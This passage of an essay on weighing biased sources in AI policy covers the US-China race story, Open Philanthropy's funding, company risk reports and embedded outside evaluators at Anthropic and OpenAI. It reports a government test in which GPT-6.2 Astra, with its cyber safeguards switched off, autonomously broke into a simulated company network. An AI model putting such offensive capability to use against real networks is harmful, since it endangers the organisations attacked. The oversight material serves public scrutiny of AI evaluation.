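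This is partly a statement against interest. Schmidt had invested in dozens of AI companies, and in January 2025 Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war, so both might have been expected to welcome a huge government programme. But such a programme could also have taken the most valuable work away from private companies, which their investors would not want. The paper still called for more American chip factories and stronger military use of AI.

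The paper's conclusion is more surprising than the commission's, so it deserves more weight. Readers can also judge the argument for themselves. Its main weakness is that each government would need to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence, and a government that overestimated a rival might attack for no reason. The United States could not count Soviet missiles in 1958, and a laboratory's progress is harder to observe than a launch site.

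*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which is that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war, and hurried developers could lose control of the system. The paper distinguishes this race from the more common American goal of keeping a general lead in technology, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

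### Who promotes the AI race?

The commission assumed that China was competing in a race to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disputed this in a 2025 paper that called the race "the most dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the paper at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West and did not match how people in China talked about AI. Many of the story's best-known promoters stood to gain from it through investments, looser regulation or influence. He saw the real race to AGI as one between companies, most of them based in the United States.

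There is good evidence that people use the story this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI argued against some rules, including some on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt American prospects against China. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At the same hearing the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who later co-chaired the SCSP's fusion commission, said much the same.

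But a convenient claim can still be true, and the evidence on Chinese capability has changed since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. The benchmark scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that China's best models were only months behind by December 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi and check the scores, so this evidence does not depend on who promotes the race story. However China's leaders describe the competition, a country that close behind is a serious competitor.

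A second reply is that Chinese companies and institutions have started to behave more like competitors. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, called superintelligence the company's goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that the Bank of China would put a trillion yuan into the AI industry and that the government had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These reports are good evidence that China values its AI industry and wants to protect it, but much weaker evidence that the government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries.

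Many people who believe in the race also have nothing to sell, but this counts for less if they learned about Chinese AI from people who have something to sell. Ó hÉigeartaigh has long argued for cooperation with Chinese researchers on AI safety. The finding that the race is a fiction suits that work, so it deserves some discount too.

By late 2026 the competition in capability could no longer be called a "fiction." Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds up better for Chinese intentions, on which there is still little public evidence. The Gaither committee made a similar leap from Soviet capacity to Soviet plans. Such a mistake could also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans insist that it already is.

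### Open Philanthropy and its critics

People who warn that AI itself could be catastrophic also have sponsors. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes that year's public warnings as a contest between factions, some fearing distant catastrophes, some worried about present harms such as deepfakes, and others concerned with business or national security.

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of work on the catastrophes. In October 2023 the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that it funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a programme run by the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December he reported that the RAND Corporation had helped write parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy during the year.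 RAND's president was Jason Matheny, the former NSCAI commissioner whose Georgetown centre had also started with Open Philanthropy's money.

Critics said that concern with human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans. They also said that licences for advanced AI, which some of the network's members favoured, would protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy for years, was married to Anthropic's president.

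Horizon replied that it did not push its fellows towards particular policies. The timing also makes a financial motive less likely, since Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. Some of the policies Open Philanthropy indirectly supported would have cost the companies money. In 2024 an arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, sponsored a California bill that would have made the largest AI developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic asked for changes before giving it lukewarm support, and the governor vetoed it.

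The complaint about profits is therefore fairly weak. Selection is a more serious concern. A donor who believes that AI could kill everyone will mostly fund people who think this is plausible, and their papers and briefings will reflect that worry. When ten organisations with the same funder all warn of catastrophe, a reader should count this as much less than ten separate opinions. Readers should also pay close attention when a grantee concludes that a particular danger is small, because they would not expect that conclusion from the funding.

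### When companies warn about their own products

An AI company that calls its own model dangerous may be speaking against its own interest, or it may be advertising, because a system that could threaten the world sounds worth paying for. If the warnings are advertising, the company's internal documents should describe the danger as less serious than its public ones do.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a small test of this. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which the non-profit evaluator METR had read. There, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR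 calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The public statement was a little calmer than the private one, the opposite of what we would expect from advertising. The difference may instead reflect a wish to look safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company has an obvious reason to prefer the view that it is still below such a threshold.

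In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, and later proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Slower progress would cost Anthropic sales, so the proposal is more credible than a request for subsidies. But Anthropic was among the leaders, and an industry-wide limit might help keep it there. Readers should give more weight to what a company does alone, at its own expense, than to rules it proposes for the whole industry.

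### A government test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that experts had reviewed the network's security and nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

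The institute has its own interests. It may get a bigger budget if it finds dangers, and it depends on AI companies for access to their models. The British government also wants those companies to invest in the country, which gives it a reason to prefer reassuring findings. But these interests could not easily have changed the main result. The model either reached its target or did not, the institute tested the older model on the same network, and OpenAI would have had good reason to object to a false claim about its product.

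The institute also published the test's limitations. It had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do under those conditions but, as Thesis9 points out, it does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

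Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their defences now. This is probably good advice, but it is the judgement of an agency whose job is to make people take security seriously, so a reader should discount it more than the test result. Few outsiders could repeat the test, though, because they would need the simulated network and a version of the model without safeguards.

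### Evaluators inside the companies

Private companies now hold much of the most important evidence about AI, and neither governments nor universities can see it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that such evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

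Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and much the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using terms the companies and evaluators have published.

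| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can keep out of print | Material in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
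| What the evaluator can disclose about this | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether they affected the findings | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish information from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. The complete findings, including those withheld from the public, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's managers will not be the only ones to see them.

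These terms are weaker than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices but pointed out that in September Altman had pledged the same employee-level access that Anthropic offered. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Goodfire's role is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training, which Mowshowitz thought looked more like contract work than independent assessment.

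METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report from inside the company, shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers.

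When a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text, the company refused. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that its redactions made the work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This seems a reasonable compromise, since Anthropic objected to helping its competitors and the committee is not a competitor. Unlike the NSCAI's papers, METR's evidence is not open to freedom-of-information requests.

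The public therefore has METR's judgement without most of the evidence for it, so readers need to know how independent METR is. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that some of those employees also use. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners get their authority from the law.

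These are good objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they do less to discredit it as a source of information. METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, including the one on the early-warning threshold, and has told readers how much evidence was missing. An evaluator simply protecting Anthropic would have had little reason to do either.

Funding may become a bigger problem as this work grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping organisations adopt AI, so a finding that the models were unsafe to use would hurt its own business. Anthropic has said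 that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support evaluators. If a public body collected a levy from all AI developers and distributed the money, that would at least stop each company from choosing and paying its own evaluator.

### The opposite error

Readers can easily discount a biased source too much. In the worked example, the alarm from the panel of pessimists still raised the reader's belief from 30% to 33%. A warning from a biased source is weak evidence for a threat, but it is not evidence against it. Someone who ignored the biodefence panel because of its donors, or Robert Sprague because of his electronics company, would have missed a sound warning.

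A small or unchanged probability can also be enough to act on. A 33% chance of a serious attack would justify considerable preparation, even though the panel's alarm had barely raised it. The discount determines how much a reader should learn from a report, but what to do also depends on the possible harm and the cost of the remedy.

People also tend to apply the discount to sponsors they dislike. Some readers dismiss Schmidt's warnings about China because of his investments but accept a warning about extinction from an organisation that Moskovitz funds, and the reverse is just as common. In either case, the reader should be able to point to evidence that justifies the difference.

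### Questions to ask

- Would these authors ever have reached the opposite conclusion? Team B's organisers chose people who almost certainly would not.
- What would the authors or their sponsor lose if the government took the advice? Schmidt and Wang argued against a project that might have brought their companies a great deal of money.
- Can anyone outside check the main claim? Researchers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, but they cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate.
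- Is the claim about what a rival can do or about what it intends? Good Chinese models are evidence of the first and say little about the second.
- What would prove the authors wrong, and by when? The Gaither committee's timetable could fail, and did. The SCSP's "critical window" of 2025 to 2030 has no such test.
- Do the reports that agree have different authors, evidence and funders? The Gaither and Rockefeller panels had both people and estimates in common.
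- Who decided what to leave out? Transluce can write its own report on OpenAI, but it cannot publish results on models that the company keeps for internal use.
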